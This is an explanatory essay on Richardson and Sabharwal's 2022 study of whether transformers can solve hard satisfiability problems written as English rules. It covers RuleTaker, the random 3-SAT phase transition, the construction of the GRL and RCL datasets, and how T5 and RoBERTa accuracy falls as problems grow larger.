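# Richardson and Sabharwal on rule reasoning in transformers through natural language satisfiability

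## What did the paper ask that earlier tests of rule reasoning had not?

In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2022), Kyle Richardson and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI asked whether transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, can reason with rules written in English that pose a computationally hard problem. After enough training, their models averaged above 90 percent accuracy on new problems of the sizes they had trained on, but on much larger problems accuracy fell towards the 50 percent expected from guessing.

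Unlike earlier tests, the paper asked whether transformers could solve hard rule-reasoning problems. Previous experiments had already produced transformers that handled English rules almost without error, and Richardson had worked on the best known of those experiments.

### RuleTaker

Since John McCarthy's Advice Taker of 1959, researchers in artificial intelligence have wanted programs that take in explicit knowledge and draw conclusions from it. Usually people first had to translate the knowledge into formal logic, which was laborious. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, skipped that step by writing the facts and rules as English sentences and training a transformer to judge whether a further sentence follows from them.

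Clark and colleagues mainly used RoBERTa, a model already pre-trained on large amounts of English text. They fine-tuned it as a classifier by continuing its training on labelled examples of the new task. The model takes in the facts, the rules and the statement to be judged as one text and outputs a single number. A number above zero counts as "true", and anything else counts as "false". The model doesn't write out a proof, so an experimenter sees only the answer.

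A program generated the examples in the RuleTaker dataset. For each one, it drew a random theory of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules, derived everything that follows from it, and used templates to put the result into English. In one theory, the rabbit eats the bald eagle, anyone who eats the bald eagle but not the rabbit is furry, and anyone furry likes the cat. Nothing in the theory establishes whether the rabbit eats the rabbit, but RuleTaker makes a closed-world assumption, so any statement without a proof counts as false. "The rabbit likes the cat" is therefore true after two steps of inference: the rabbit is furry, so it likes the cat.

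Clark and colleagues graded questions by depth, the number of inference steps the proof needs, from 0 (the answer is stated in the text) to 5. Their models scored about 99 percent on theories not in the training data. A model trained on questions up to depth 3 got 97.6 percent of the depth-5 questions right, but one trained only up to depth 2 got 37.2 percent. When crowdworkers rephrased the theories in freer English, a model whose training included some of the rephrased examples scored 98.8 percent. Clark and colleagues concluded that transformers can serve as limited "soft theorem provers", but left open whether the models were really reasoning. Several groups built on the result, and by 2021 the common view was that transformers are surprisingly good at deduction in English.

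Some of the 2020 results already suggested a problem with the sample of problems. On a hand-written set of rules about electrical circuits, the model trained on problems with the most reasoning steps scored 76.7 percent, while a model trained on problems of at most one step scored 97.5 percent. Clark and colleagues traced almost all the failures to a kind of question that their generator had very rarely produced. They also deleted sentences on which a proof depended, one at a time. Each deletion should have changed the model's answer from true to false, but the answer changed in 81 percent of about 20,000 cases.

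### Entailment as satisfiability

A model could score 99 percent on a test either because it had learned to reason with rules or because the questions were easy. Distinguishing the two requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model. Richardson and Sabharwal took theirs from the study of Boolean satisfiability.

A Boolean variable stands for a statement that is either true or false. A clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or", and a formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. The handbook chapter *Satisfiability Solvers* (Gomes, Kautz and colleagues, 2008) gives the example (a or not b), (not a or c or d), (b or d). Making a, b and c true satisfies all three clauses whatever the value of d, so the formula is satisfiable. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause.

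Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but finding one that works may not be, because n variables allow 2ⁿ assignments, or about a million billion for 50 variables. SAT belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". It is also NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for all of them. Every known method for SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Difficulty also depends on clause size. Fast methods exist when each clause has two variables (2-SAT), but with three (3-SAT) the problem is already NP-complete.

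Richardson and Sabharwal show the connection to English with a small theory about two people. Bob is round, and Alan is blue, rough and young. Anyone round is big, every rough person is green, and no big person is green. Each rule stands for two clauses, one about Bob and one about Alan. For instance, "Anyone round is big" becomes "Bob is not round, or Bob is big" and the same for Alan, since an if-then sentence fails only when its condition holds and its conclusion does not. The theory is satisfiable because every sentence in it is true if Bob is round and big but neither green nor rough, and Alan is blue, rough, young and green but neither big nor round.

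In RuleTaker, the question is whether the theory entails that Alan is green. A theory entails a statement if every assignment that makes the theory true also makes the statement true. This holds exactly when no assignment makes the theory true and the statement false, which means that the theory together with the statement's negation is unsatisfiable. For this reason, Franco, Martin and Zhang (2009), in *A History of Satisfiability*, treat entailment and satisfiability as definable in terms of each other, and a program that decides one can decide the other.

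To prove "Alan is green", we can add "Alan is not green" to the theory. Since Alan is rough and every rough person is green, Alan would then be both green and not green. No assignment allows that, so the theory entails that Alan is green. To refute "Bob is green", we can add the statement itself and look for the same kind of contradiction.

A statement such as "Bob is young" is different, because the theory is satisfiable both with it and with its negation. The satisfiability reading therefore makes it unknown, whereas the closed-world assumption would make it false. So Richardson and Sabharwal used a later version of RuleTaker, which Tafjord, Mishra and Clark had released in 2021 with the labels yes, no and unknown. They checked its labels against their own solver-based program and corrected the roughly 1 percent that didn't match.

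### Forced conclusions and search

Refuting "Bob is green" takes four clauses:

- Bob is round.
- Bob is not round, or Bob is big.
- Bob is not big, or Bob is not green.
- Bob is green (the statement under test).

The first clause has only one member, so Bob must be round. That rules out the first half of the second clause and leaves "Bob is big" as the only way to satisfy it. This in turn rules out the first half of the third clause, so Bob cannot be green, which contradicts the fourth clause. Computer scientists call this procedure unit propagation. It requires no guessing or backtracking and runs in time proportional to the length of the formula, and many solvers use it only as a preparatory step. RuleTaker's depth counts steps much like these, so a question of depth 5 takes more steps of the same sort than a question of depth 2 but is not a harder kind of problem.

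Without facts, propagation may have nowhere to start. For example, a solver might have only four rules: if Bob is round, he is big; if he is round, he is not big; if he is not round, he is big; if he is not round, he is not big. None of these gives a clause with a single member, so the solver has to make a guess, called a decision, such as that Bob is round. The first two rules then force Bob to be both big and not big. This is a conflict, so the solver backtracks, meaning it withdraws the guess.

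DPLL, the basic search procedure from the early 1960s, would next try the opposite guess. Modern solvers also use clause learning, which stores the reason for the failure as an extra clause, here "Bob is not round", and uses it for the rest of the search. The new clause triggers more propagation, and the last two rules conflict. With no guess left to undo, the solver reports that the rules are unsatisfiable, after one decision and two conflicts.

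The example is tiny, and its clauses have two members each, so even large problems of its type can be solved quickly. When clauses have three members, a guess that narrows a clause often still leaves two possibilities open. More guesses are then needed, and each one can double the number of combinations to try. Counts of decisions and conflicts show how much of this work a problem requires, which gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any transformer.

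### Two questions about a test

Richardson and Sabharwal asked whether the problems in any test of logical reasoning are "hard in some objective computational sense". They split this into whether the test's language can express hard problems and whether the method used to sample problems draws hard ones.

RuleTaker meets the first condition. One rule in the original data says that the tiger is cold if it is neither big nor blue, which is equivalent to the clause "big or blue or cold". Varying where "not" appears in such rules produces every kind of three-variable clause, so any 3-SAT formula can be written as a RuleTaker theory. A program that could quickly decide whether any such theory is satisfiable could therefore quickly decide 3-SAT. Richardson and Sabharwal conclude from this that the RuleTaker language is NP-complete.

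NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. It guarantees that some theories in the language are hard, but implies nothing about how often a random generator will produce one. Gomes and colleagues recount a finding from the early 1990s that most randomly generated SAT problems are surprisingly easy, often solvable in linear time. The hardest ones occur only in a narrow range of the generator's settings, near the point where random formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable.

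RuleTaker's generator favoured easy problems in other ways too. It supplied every theory with facts, and each fact is a one-member clause from which propagation can start. It computed the labels by forward inference, applying the rules layer by layer, and discarded theories that were inconsistent or had circular negations. As a result, no answer in the original closed-world data depends on search. When Richardson and Sabharwal translated the later version into SAT and ran a standard solver on it, the median problem needed no decisions and produced no conflicts.

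The 99 percent therefore showed that a transformer can learn to trace chains of forced conclusions, including chains somewhat longer than those in its training. It left open whether a transformer could cope when nothing is forced, and models with near-perfect RuleTaker scores turned out to do little better than chance on harder theories in the same style.

Richardson and Sabharwal argue that demonstrating that a model can learn an algorithmic skill requires showing that it solves the hardest instances of the problem. Taken literally, this standard is too strict, since no known SAT algorithm stays fast on the hardest formulas as they grow. But it is reasonable for small problems, and they used only problems that an ordinary solver can solve easily. A transformer's failure on those can't be blamed on the general intractability of SAT.

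Selsam and colleagues had already trained a neural network for SAT on logical formulas in 2018. Richardson and Sabharwal added the combination of English sentences, pretrained transformers of the kind that had done well on RuleTaker, and a deliberate search for hard cases.

### The authors' earlier work

Before RuleTaker, Richardson had worked on language inference with Hu, Moss and Sabharwal in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. They used semantic fragments to test models of natural language inference, the task of detecting whether one description follows from another or contradicts it. A semantic fragment is a small, artificial piece of English, generated from a formal theory so that the experimenter controls how complex its meaning is. One kind of item tests a single conditional. The model is told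 that Anne has been to Tampa if Joe has been to Potsdam, and that Joe has been to Potsdam, and must decide whether Anne has been to Tampa. Clark and colleagues report that neural models learned this with over 97 percent accuracy. RuleTaker then tested chains of rules, and the 2022 paper tested problems that require search.

Sabharwal had until then worked largely on SAT. His doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, *Algorithmic applications of propositional proof complexity* (2005), deals with how long logical proofs have to be and what this implies for solvers. He worked there with Paul Beame and Henry Kautz. The three gave the first precise account of clause learning as a proof system in *Understanding the Power of Clause Learning*, and developed it at length in a journal article, *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2004).

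Beame and colleagues compared clause learning with resolution, a proof system whose single rule infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when repeated use of the rule leads to a clause with no members. Plain DPLL search corresponds to a restricted form of resolution that uses each derived clause only once and must derive it again each time it is needed. They proved that clause learning permits exponentially shorter proofs than this restricted form on some families of formulas, and that a slight variant of clause learning, with unlimited restarts of the search, is as powerful as unrestricted resolution. A short proof helps a solver only if the solver can find it, so they also used information about the structure of the original problem to guide the decisions of zChaff, a popular solver, and obtained exponential speed-ups on one class of formulas.

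After Washington, Sabharwal spent five years at Cornell and more than three at IBM Watson, according to AI2's profile page *Ashish Sabharwal*. In the slides of a 2011 talk, *Modern SAT Solvers*, he thanks Carla Gomes and Bart Selman for the Cornell years. The three of them wrote the handbook chapter on solvers with Kautz. While at IBM, he also entered solvers in competitions with Yuri Malitsky, Horst Samulowitz and Meinolf Sellmann. Their Industrial Satisfiability Solver solved 499 of 600 problems in the application track of the 2012 SAT Challenge, according to the challenge's *Results*. It came third overall in that track and first among solvers that combine several interacting programs. *Winners per category* lists their solver CSHCpar8 as the winner of one category at the 2013 SAT Competition, with a score of 234.

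The 2022 paper's method for generating hard problems comes from work that Selman published with David Mitchell and Hector Levesque in 1996, before Sabharwal joined Selman at Cornell. Richardson and Sabharwal cite none of Sabharwal's papers on SAT, so the link between his solver research and their study of transformers is an inference from his training and his collaborators. The best support for it is the handbook chapter, which explains why random sampling usually misses the hard cases. Sabharwal co-wrote that chapter more than a decade before he and Richardson asked whether RuleTaker's sampling found them.

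## How does the paper build hard reasoning problems in English?

For each problem, Richardson and Sabharwal drew a random Boolean formula, usually with three variables in every clause, and then turned each clause into an English sentence with the same meaning. The difficulty therefore has to come from the choice of formula.

### The phase transition

A program draws a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses by picking three different variables for each clause and negating each one with probability one half. Whether the formula is satisfiable depends mostly on the clause-to-variable ratio, α = m/n. Nearly every formula is satisfiable when α is low, and a solver soon finds an assignment that works, while at high α nearly every formula is unsatisfiable and the solver runs into contradictions early. The share of satisfiable formulas drops steeply around one value of α in between,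 and the drop gets steeper as the number of variables grows. Researchers call this drop a phase transition, a term borrowed from physics.

In 1991, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor argued in *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* that the hard instances of many NP-complete problems cluster at such a transition. They tried satisfiability, graph colouring and the search for a round trip that visits every point of a network once. Their explanation was that problems near the transition have many very different near-solutions. A search program can follow one of these almost to the end before it fails, and must then undo much of its work. But they could produce hard satisfiability problems only by translating graph-colouring problems into logic.

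Selman, Mitchell and Levesque generated hard problems directly from random clauses of fixed length. According to *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF*, they ran a simple DPLL-type search procedure on random formulas with various ratios of clauses to variables. The procedure needed little search at low ratios, far more at the transition from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas, and less again beyond it.

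The contrast is large once there are enough variables. In *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, Crawford and Auton (1996) counted how often their solver branched on formulas with 200 variables. Near the crossover point, where half the formulas are satisfiable, it branched nearly 1,300 times on average, and the easiest unsatisfiable formula took 305 branches. At ten clauses per variable, the average was about 8 branches. They also tried a million formulas at each of several clause-to-variable ratios between 1.8 and 3, and the hardest of those was many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable formula near the crossover point.

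For large formulas, the transition lies near α = 4.27. Mu and Hoos, in *Empirical Complexity of Random 3-SAT*, give a limit of 4.26675 from the cavity method, a non-rigorous technique of statistical physics. *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (2017) gives a slightly lower figure based on simulations with up to 375 variables, at most 4.262 under a mild assumption.

The gap is too small to matter for problems with a few dozen variables. *The complexity threshold of random 3-SAT* lists the existence of a single fixed threshold as a conjecture, supported by experiments and arguments from physics.

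A short calculation gives an upper bound. Take any one assignment of true and false to the variables. Of the eight ways to place negations in a clause, exactly one makes the clause false under that assignment, so the assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8 and all m clauses with probability (7/8)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ assignments, so the expected number that satisfy the whole formula is

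2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ.

This equals 1 when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. At any higher ratio, the expected number shrinks towards zero as n grows. Every satisfiable formula has at least one satisfying assignment, so the share of satisfiable formulas can't exceed the expected number and also shrinks towards zero.

Below 5.19 clauses per variable, the average number of satisfying assignments doesn't show whether most formulas are satisfiable, because a minority with enormous numbers of solutions can keep the average high. Crawford and Auton drew 10,000 formulas with 100 variables and 429 clauses, and only 49.7 percent were satisfiable, even though the expected number of satisfying assignments at that setting is about 168,000. The true threshold is therefore well below 5.19.

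### Small formulas

The paper's main set of food problems has only 5 to 12 variables, and at such sizes the half-satisfiable point lies above 4.27. Crawford and Auton fitted a curve to its position for 20 to 300 variables:

m = 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3).

Dividing by n gives about 5.2 clauses per variable for 12 variables and 4.3 for 50. Cardillo, Khyari and Straccia (2025), in *MILP-SAT-GNN*, print the formula without the minus sign in the exponent, which would put the half-satisfiable point for 200 variables at about 2,844 clauses. Crawford and Auton measured it at about 853.

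Even with the right sign, the fit is only a rough guide for small n. At 20 variables it is about one clause too high. A straight line that they had fitted to the same data, m = 4.24n + 5.55, gives 4.7 clauses per variable at 12 variables, while the curve gives 5.2. With three variables, each clause rules out exactly one of the eight assignments, so a formula is unsatisfiable only if it contains all eight possible clauses. Half of all formulas do at around 19 clauses, but the curve puts that point at 41.

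The expected-number argument shows that the fit is also wrong for every size from three to eight variables. If half the formulas are satisfiable, the average number of satisfying assignments per formula must be at least one half, which limits the number of clauses m to about 5.19(n + 1) for n variables. For five variables the limit is 31 clauses, and the fit again gives 41.

Richardson and Sabharwal plotted the share of satisfiable formulas for samples with 5 to 15 variables, adjusting the range of α heuristically for each size. They drew most of their problems from settings where the chance of satisfiability is 0.5 ± 0.1. They call this hard sampling, and distinguish it from naive sampling, which uses a wide range of α, and biased sampling, which uses the easy extremes. In Crawford and Auton's data for 20 variables, the chance of satisfiability is within 0.5 ± 0.1 from about 88 to 95 clauses.

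Sampling near the transition also removes a shortcut. Far from the transition, anyone can guess the answer by counting the rules. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) makes the same point. Inside the band, a guess based only on the numbers of rules and variables is right at most about 60 percent of the time. This may be the greater benefit for problems this small, since they need little search wherever they are sampled. At 25 variables, Crawford and Auton's solver branched only 2.5 times on average, even where half the problems were satisfiable.

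### From clauses to sentences

The generating program starts with n variables, a permitted range for α, and a stock of English nouns and sentence templates. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Start an empty problem and choose a number of clauses m for which m/n lies in the permitted range.
2. For each clause, choose a size: three variables with probability p_int, otherwise two.
3. Pick that many different variables at random.
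4. Negate each of them with probability p_neg.
5. Pick a template of the right size and fill it with the nouns that stand for the chosen variables.
6. Add the sentence to the problem. After m sentences, add the problem to the dataset and begin another, until the dataset is complete.

Setting p_int to 1 gives pure 3-SAT, the paper's main focus, and setting it to 0 gives 2-SAT. Values in between mix the two and change the ratio α at which formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction* reports that large random 2-SAT formulas switch at α = 1, so a ratio suited to pure 3-SAT would make a formula with mostly two-variable clauses almost certainly unsatisfiable.

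When p_neg is one half, every possible clause is equally likely. There are 80 possible three-variable clauses over five variables and 1,760 over twelve. Richardson and Sabharwal also generated shorter clauses and single facts by dropping the requirement in step 3 that the variables differ. They used these to make harder theories in RuleTaker's style.

### Rules about food

The Grounded Rule Language (GRL) has one basic template, "If (no) X and (no) Y then (not) Z", and about 50 nouns for food. The clause (not carrot or steak or apples) is false only when there is carrot but no steak and no apples. The sentence "If carrot and not steak then apples" is false only in that same case, so the two are equivalent. As in RuleTaker, any three-variable clause can be written this way, by negating two of its members to form the "if" part and making the third the conclusion.

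Richardson and Sabharwal illustrate the language with three rules:

- If carrot and not steak then apples: (not carrot or steak or apples).
- If apples and grapes then no carrots: (not apples or not grapes or not carrot).
- If no carrots and no steak then not apples: (carrot or steak or not apples).

Their Boolean solution makes carrot, steak and apples false and grapes true. The first rule holds because there is no carrot, and the second because there are no apples. The third holds because its condition and conclusion are both true.

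This example is easy because it has only three rules for four nouns. Each rule excludes two of the 16 assignments, and no assignment breaks more than one rule, so ten solutions remain. A twelve-noun problem from the critical region has roughly 60 rules. By the formula above, on average only one or two of its 4,096 assignments satisfy them all.

Madusanka and colleagues object that such sentences are "hardly natural-sounding", citing the carrot rule. Richardson and Sabharwal had anticipated this objection and suggest reading the rules as recipes, as in if you have carrot and not steak, then you need to have apples. They left out the verbs because some of their models accept only a limited number of tokens (words or word fragments), and because the missing words don't change the logical problem.

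Space was a real constraint, because T5's pre-training used texts of at most 512 tokens. The short carrot rule has seven words and the full one thirteen, so 60 rules come to about 420 words in the short form and 780 in the full form. The reply justifies the wording as a way to test logic, but GRL still isn't much of a test of English, since a reader needs to understand only "if", "and", "then" and a few forms of negation.

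### Rules about people

The Grounded Relative Clause Fragment (RCL) is closer to ordinary English. Its main construction comes from work by Ian Pratt-Hartmann, who later criticized GRL, on how hard satisfiability is in different fragments of English. Some sentences are general rules, such as "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker" and "No baker who is a gardener is a philosopher". Others are about a named person, such as "John is a doctor or a philosopher or not a baker". All three are true if John is a doctor and a baker but neither a philosopher nor a gardener.

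Each general rule becomes one clause for every named person, as with the rules about Bob and Alan, so a short text can stand for a long formula. If the theory names John and Mary, "John is a doctor" and "Mary is a doctor" are separate variables, so the number of variables is the number of nouns times the number of people. The general rules in RCL use only 5 to 8 nouns, but the expanded formulas have 16 to 70 variables. For example, eight nouns and two people give 16 variables, and seven nouns and ten people give 70.

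Each template concerns only one person. None can express a rule such as "If John is a doctor, then Mary is a baker", so no clause in the expanded formula contains variables for two people. The formula therefore splits into separate parts, one for each person, and is satisfiable exactly when every part is. Richardson and Sabharwal don't discuss this consequence.

A problem with 70 variables has more than a billion trillion possible assignments. If it splits into ten parts, one per person, with seven variables each, it requires at most 128 checks per part, or 1,280 in all. To prove the problem unsatisfiable, a solver needs to find only one part that is contradictory. The total number of variables therefore reflects how many small problems there are to check more than how much search any one of them requires.

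Splitting a problem into a separate part for each person also affects the sampling. Richardson and Sabharwal acknowledge that the expanded formulas aren't strictly random 3-SAT, but argue that copying the rules preserves the clause-to-variable ratio and so produces the same kind of phase transition. However, if a whole problem is satisfiable half the time, each person's part must be satisfiable at least half the time, and typically more often when there are many people, so a problem can be in the critical region while most of its parts are in the easier, satisfiable region.

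### How much search the problems need

Richardson and Sabharwal ran Z3, a standard theorem prover, on their datasets and on RuleTaker, and counted the prover's conflicts and decisions. GRL-eval is a separate set of larger food problems that they kept out of training.

| Dataset | Problems | Conflicts, mean / median | Decisions, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 130,000 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 6.6 / 0.0 |
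| GRL, 5–12 variables | 187,000 | 3.4 / 4.0 | 5.4 / 4.0 |
| RCL, 16–70 variables | 219,000 | 7.6 / 6.0 | 29.7 / 6.0 |
| GRL-eval, 20–50 variables | 17,000 | 22.0 / 13.0 | 29.3 / 13.0 |

GRL's lower average number of decisions (5.4 versus RuleTaker's 6.6) is consistent with the claim that GRL is harder, because conflicts are the better sign of difficulty here. At least half of the RuleTaker problems needed no decisions, so a minority with many decisions must account for the average, and those decisions led to almost no conflicts. When a theory leaves a variable open, a solver may have to pick a value for it, and if either value works, the choice causes no conflict. Richardson and Sabharwal also warn that decision counts in particular depend on a solver's internal workings.

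The conflict counts also fit the deduction about RCL. RCL problems have up to 70 variables but caused 7.6 conflicts on average, about a third as many as the GRL-eval problems, which have at most 50 variables. Formulas that divide into small independent parts would produce that pattern.

Richardson and Sabharwal note that even the new problems are far simpler than those in mainstream SAT research. They kept the problems small partly because of token limits and training costs, and partly to see whether models trained on small problems could solve larger ones. A computer can solve a twelve-variable problem by trying all 4,096 assignments. In Crawford and Auton's tests on a 1990s workstation, random formulas with 50 variables took less than a hundredth of a second, while those with 300 took more than two minutes on average.

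## What did the trained transformers get right, and where did they fail?

Richardson and Sabharwal mainly tested T5-large, a pre-trained transformer with about 770 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). T5 takes in and produces text, so they fine-tuned it to answer "sat" if a set of rules is satisfiable and "unsat" if it isn't. They also trained RoBERTa, which has about 355 million parameters, on the same task. Neither model writes out its reasoning before answering.

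Richardson and Sabharwal first trained the models on 60,000 warm-up problems with two variables per clause, a step they found "indispensable" for stable and efficient training. They then trained separate models on GRL, whose rules are about food, and RCL, whose rules are about people, with roughly 150,000 or more examples for each.

A biLSTM, an older kind of network without pre-training, did little better than guessing. Clark and colleagues found much the same on RuleTaker, so the biLSTM's failure doesn't show that the new problems are harder.

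### Problems of familiar size

On new problems of the sizes they had trained on, both transformers did well. These are their accuracies on GRL, in percent:

| Variables | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 94.3 | 90.7 | 88.3 | 93.4 |
| RoBERTa | 96.4 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 83.4 | 89.5 |

T5's error rate rose from 2.0 percent on problems with five variables to 11.7 percent on those with twelve. The dataset has equal numbers of each size, so a shortage of large training problems can't explain the increase. But far more twelve-variable problems are possible, so the same number of examples covers a much smaller share of them.

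Accuracy on RCL fell only slightly as the number of variables grew. T5 dropped from 95.9 percent on problems with 16 to 21 variables to 92.9 percent on those with 60 to 70, and averaged 94.7 percent. RoBERTa dropped from 96.0 to 94.0 percent over the same range and averaged 95.2 percent.

Richardson and Sabharwal designed RCL to be the more complex language, and they call the models' high scores on it "particularly intriguing". They attribute the scores to the general rules using only five to eight nouns, and to the models learning some kind of symmetry between a general rule and its copies for each named person. Such a model can apply "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker" to John in the same way as to Mary.

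A simpler explanation is that RCL problems split into small parts. Even a 70-variable problem may have no part with more than seven variables, so the closest comparison is with GRL problems of five to eight variables. T5 scored between 94.3 and 98.0 percent on those, and its RCL average falls within that range. Both explanations may be right, since a model that treats everyone alike still has to solve a small problem for each person. Either way, the RCL scores are weak evidence that a transformer can handle 70 interdependent variables. Problems with rules that link people would test that directly.

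### Larger problems

Richardson and Sabharwal also tested scale-invariance, the ability to solve problems larger than those seen in training. They compared the T5 model trained on all GRL sizes with four others, each trained on a smaller sample of problems of a single size. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on easy problems, from the extremes of the clause-to-variable ratio, followed by the accuracy on hard problems, from the critical region.

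| Variables in test problems | Trained on 5 only | Trained on 8 only | Trained on 10 only | Trained on 12 only | Trained on 5 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5 / 95.9 | 96.2 / 94.0 | 93.9 / 89.7 | 94.5 / 91.1 | 98.6 / 98.1 |
| 8 | 89.0 / 83.8 | 92.4 / 87.9 | 92.7 / 86.3 | 91.5 / 84.9 | 96.0 / 93.6 |
| 10 | 83.3 / 75.4 | 87.7 / 81.6 | 89.7 / 82.5 | 87.7 / 80.7 | 92.6 / 89.6 |
| 12 | 61.5 / 67.4 | 73.6 / 74.8 | 79.0 / 76.7 | 77.3 / 81.0 | 85.0 / 88.5 |
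| 20 | 65.6 / 60.3 | 74.4 / 67.5 | 78.6 / 70.0 | 77.8 / 70.1 | 86.5 / 80.7 |
| 30 | 59.7 / 53.5 | 67.1 / 58.3 | 71.2 / 60.1 | 70.7 / 60.3 | 84.9 / 72.7 |
| 40 | 50.8 / 50.2 | 53.5 / 51.2 | 54.7 / 51.4 | 53.3 / 51.4 | 69.8 / 61.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.1 / 50.0 | 50.1 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 59.1 / 51.8 |

The model trained only on five-variable problems scored 95.9 percent on hard problems of that size but 67.4 percent on those with twelve variables. Training on somewhat larger problems helped, but the models trained on ten and twelve variables scored almost the same on hard 20-variable problems, at 70.0 and 70.1 percent. The model trained on every size reached 80.7 percent, but it had both more examples and more variety, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

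That model's accuracy on hard problems then fell to 72.7 percent at 30 variables, 61.4 at 40 and 51.8 at 50. The 30-variable result is well above chance on problems two and a half times as large as any in its training. At 50 variables, accuracy was close to chance on the hard problems and only 59.1 percent on the easy ones.

The four single-size models all scored 50.0 or 50.1 percent at 50 variables, on easy and hard problems alike. These scores vary too little to come from random guessing. The set of 17,000 larger problems has about 2,000 for each combination of size and difficulty, and random guesses on 2,000 problems typically miss 50 percent by about one point. The models therefore probably gave nearly every 50-variable problem the same answer. This could happen because the text was too long for them to process, or because they searched for a solution, failed to find one and defaulted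 to "unsat".

### Easy for a solver, hard for a model

The models were usually more accurate on easy problems than on hard ones. On problems with twelve variables, however, four of the five models did better on the hard problems, and the model trained on all sizes scored 88.5 percent on hard problems and 85.0 percent on easy ones.

Part of the reason may be that the easy 12-variable problems were an unusual sample. Four of the five models did better on easy problems with 20 variables than on those with 12, which is odd if size makes a problem difficult. Richardson and Sabharwal chose the range of clause-to-variable ratios heuristically for each size, so the easy problems may not be equally easy at every size. They don't discuss the reversal, and this explanation is an inference from their figures.

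Solvers and trained models also need not have difficulty with the same problems. Extra rules help a solver because they make contradictions appear sooner, but they give a transformer a longer text to process. The training data for a model trained near the phase transition includes few texts with that many rules, or with very few rules. Such training also does little to teach the model to count rules, a shortcut that works only far from the transition.

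In a loosely analogous experiment, Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020, *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*) trained small networks to recognise which assignments satisfy a given formula. Random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses per variable were harder to learn than formulas with many, although both kinds are easy for solvers. Each network learned a single formula, whereas T5 had to judge formulas it had never seen, so the result shows only that how hard a formula is to learn can differ from how hard it is to solve.

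### The choice of training problems

In a smaller experiment, Richardson and Sabharwal trained three T5 models on ten-variable GRL problems and varied only how they sampled them. They then tested the models on problems with five to ten variables:

| Training sample | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Biased (easy extremes only) | 88.4 | 77.1 |
| Naive (wide range of ratios) | 89.7 | 78.7 |
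| Hard (critical region) | 92.4 | 86.4 |

Hard sampling gave the best results even on easy problems, which were the only kind the biased-sampling model had trained on. Naive sampling was barely better than biased sampling. Richardson and Sabharwal take this as a warning that a dataset built without attention to difficulty can harm a model almost as much as one with only easy problems.

The number of rules may again explain the pattern. A model trained on the extremes can learn a cutoff, answering "unsat" when a problem has more than a certain number of rules. That cutoff fails in the critical region and when the number of variables changes. With ten variables, half of random formulas are satisfiable at roughly 48 clauses, but with five variables, that point comes at no more than 31. A cutoff learned on ten-variable problems would therefore mislabel many smaller ones, which could be why the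 model with biased sampling got only 88.4 percent of the easy problems right. The experiment doesn't show whether T5 used such a cutoff.

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) give better evidence for cues of this kind, though from a different set of problems. They studied simple theories in RuleTaker's style, in which a model must say whether a statement follows from facts and rules. Adding a rule to these problems can never remove a proof, so statements are more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In one of their datasets, the answer was "true" well over half the time for problems with more than 40 rules. They argue that such patterns are inherent in reasoning problems and that removing all of them from a dataset is infeasible. Sampling near the phase transition weakens one cue, the number of rules, but others may remain.

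### Hard RuleTaker

Richardson and Sabharwal also built a harder test for models that had trained on RuleTaker. To get facts and short rules, they let a variable appear more than once in a clause and then removed the repetitions:

- (red or red or red) becomes the fact "The lion is red."
- (not red or not red or young) becomes the rule "If the lion is red then the lion is young."
- A clause with three different variables becomes a rule with two conditions, such as "If the lion is round and the lion is young then the lion is not rough."

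Richardson and Sabharwal kept theories whose rules are satisfiable and set some of the facts aside as statements to prove. In one example, a model receives the rules and the fact that the lion is not green, and must decide whether the lion is red. They limited the problems to five to seven variables to keep them close in size to the original ones.

T5 and RoBERTa models trained only on RuleTaker problems scored 97.5 and 98.7 percent, respectively, on the standard RuleTaker test, but 57.7 and 59.6 percent on the hard version. Always giving the most common answer would score 43.0 percent on the standard test and 50.0 percent on the hard one.

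Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that even a modest increase in difficulty can cause a dramatic loss of accuracy. But the mix of answers also changed, and probably the mix of facts and rules as well. With six variables, three random draws all pick the same variable only 1 time in 36, so few clauses become facts, while RuleTaker theories can have up to 16.

Zhang and colleagues found that such a change can lower accuracy by itself. Their problems need no search, because applying the rules forward from the facts always gives the answer. They generated problems in two ways. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random and then worked out which statements were true. In the second, they chose which statements were true and then picked facts and rules to match. Both methods could produce any problem of the permitted kind. BERT, the model on which RoBERTa is based, was trained on problems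 from the first method. It got 95.5 percent of the deepest questions from that method right, but 57.3 percent of equally deep questions from the second. This 38-point drop is about as large as the drop on Hard RuleTaker, even though the kind of reasoning required did not change.

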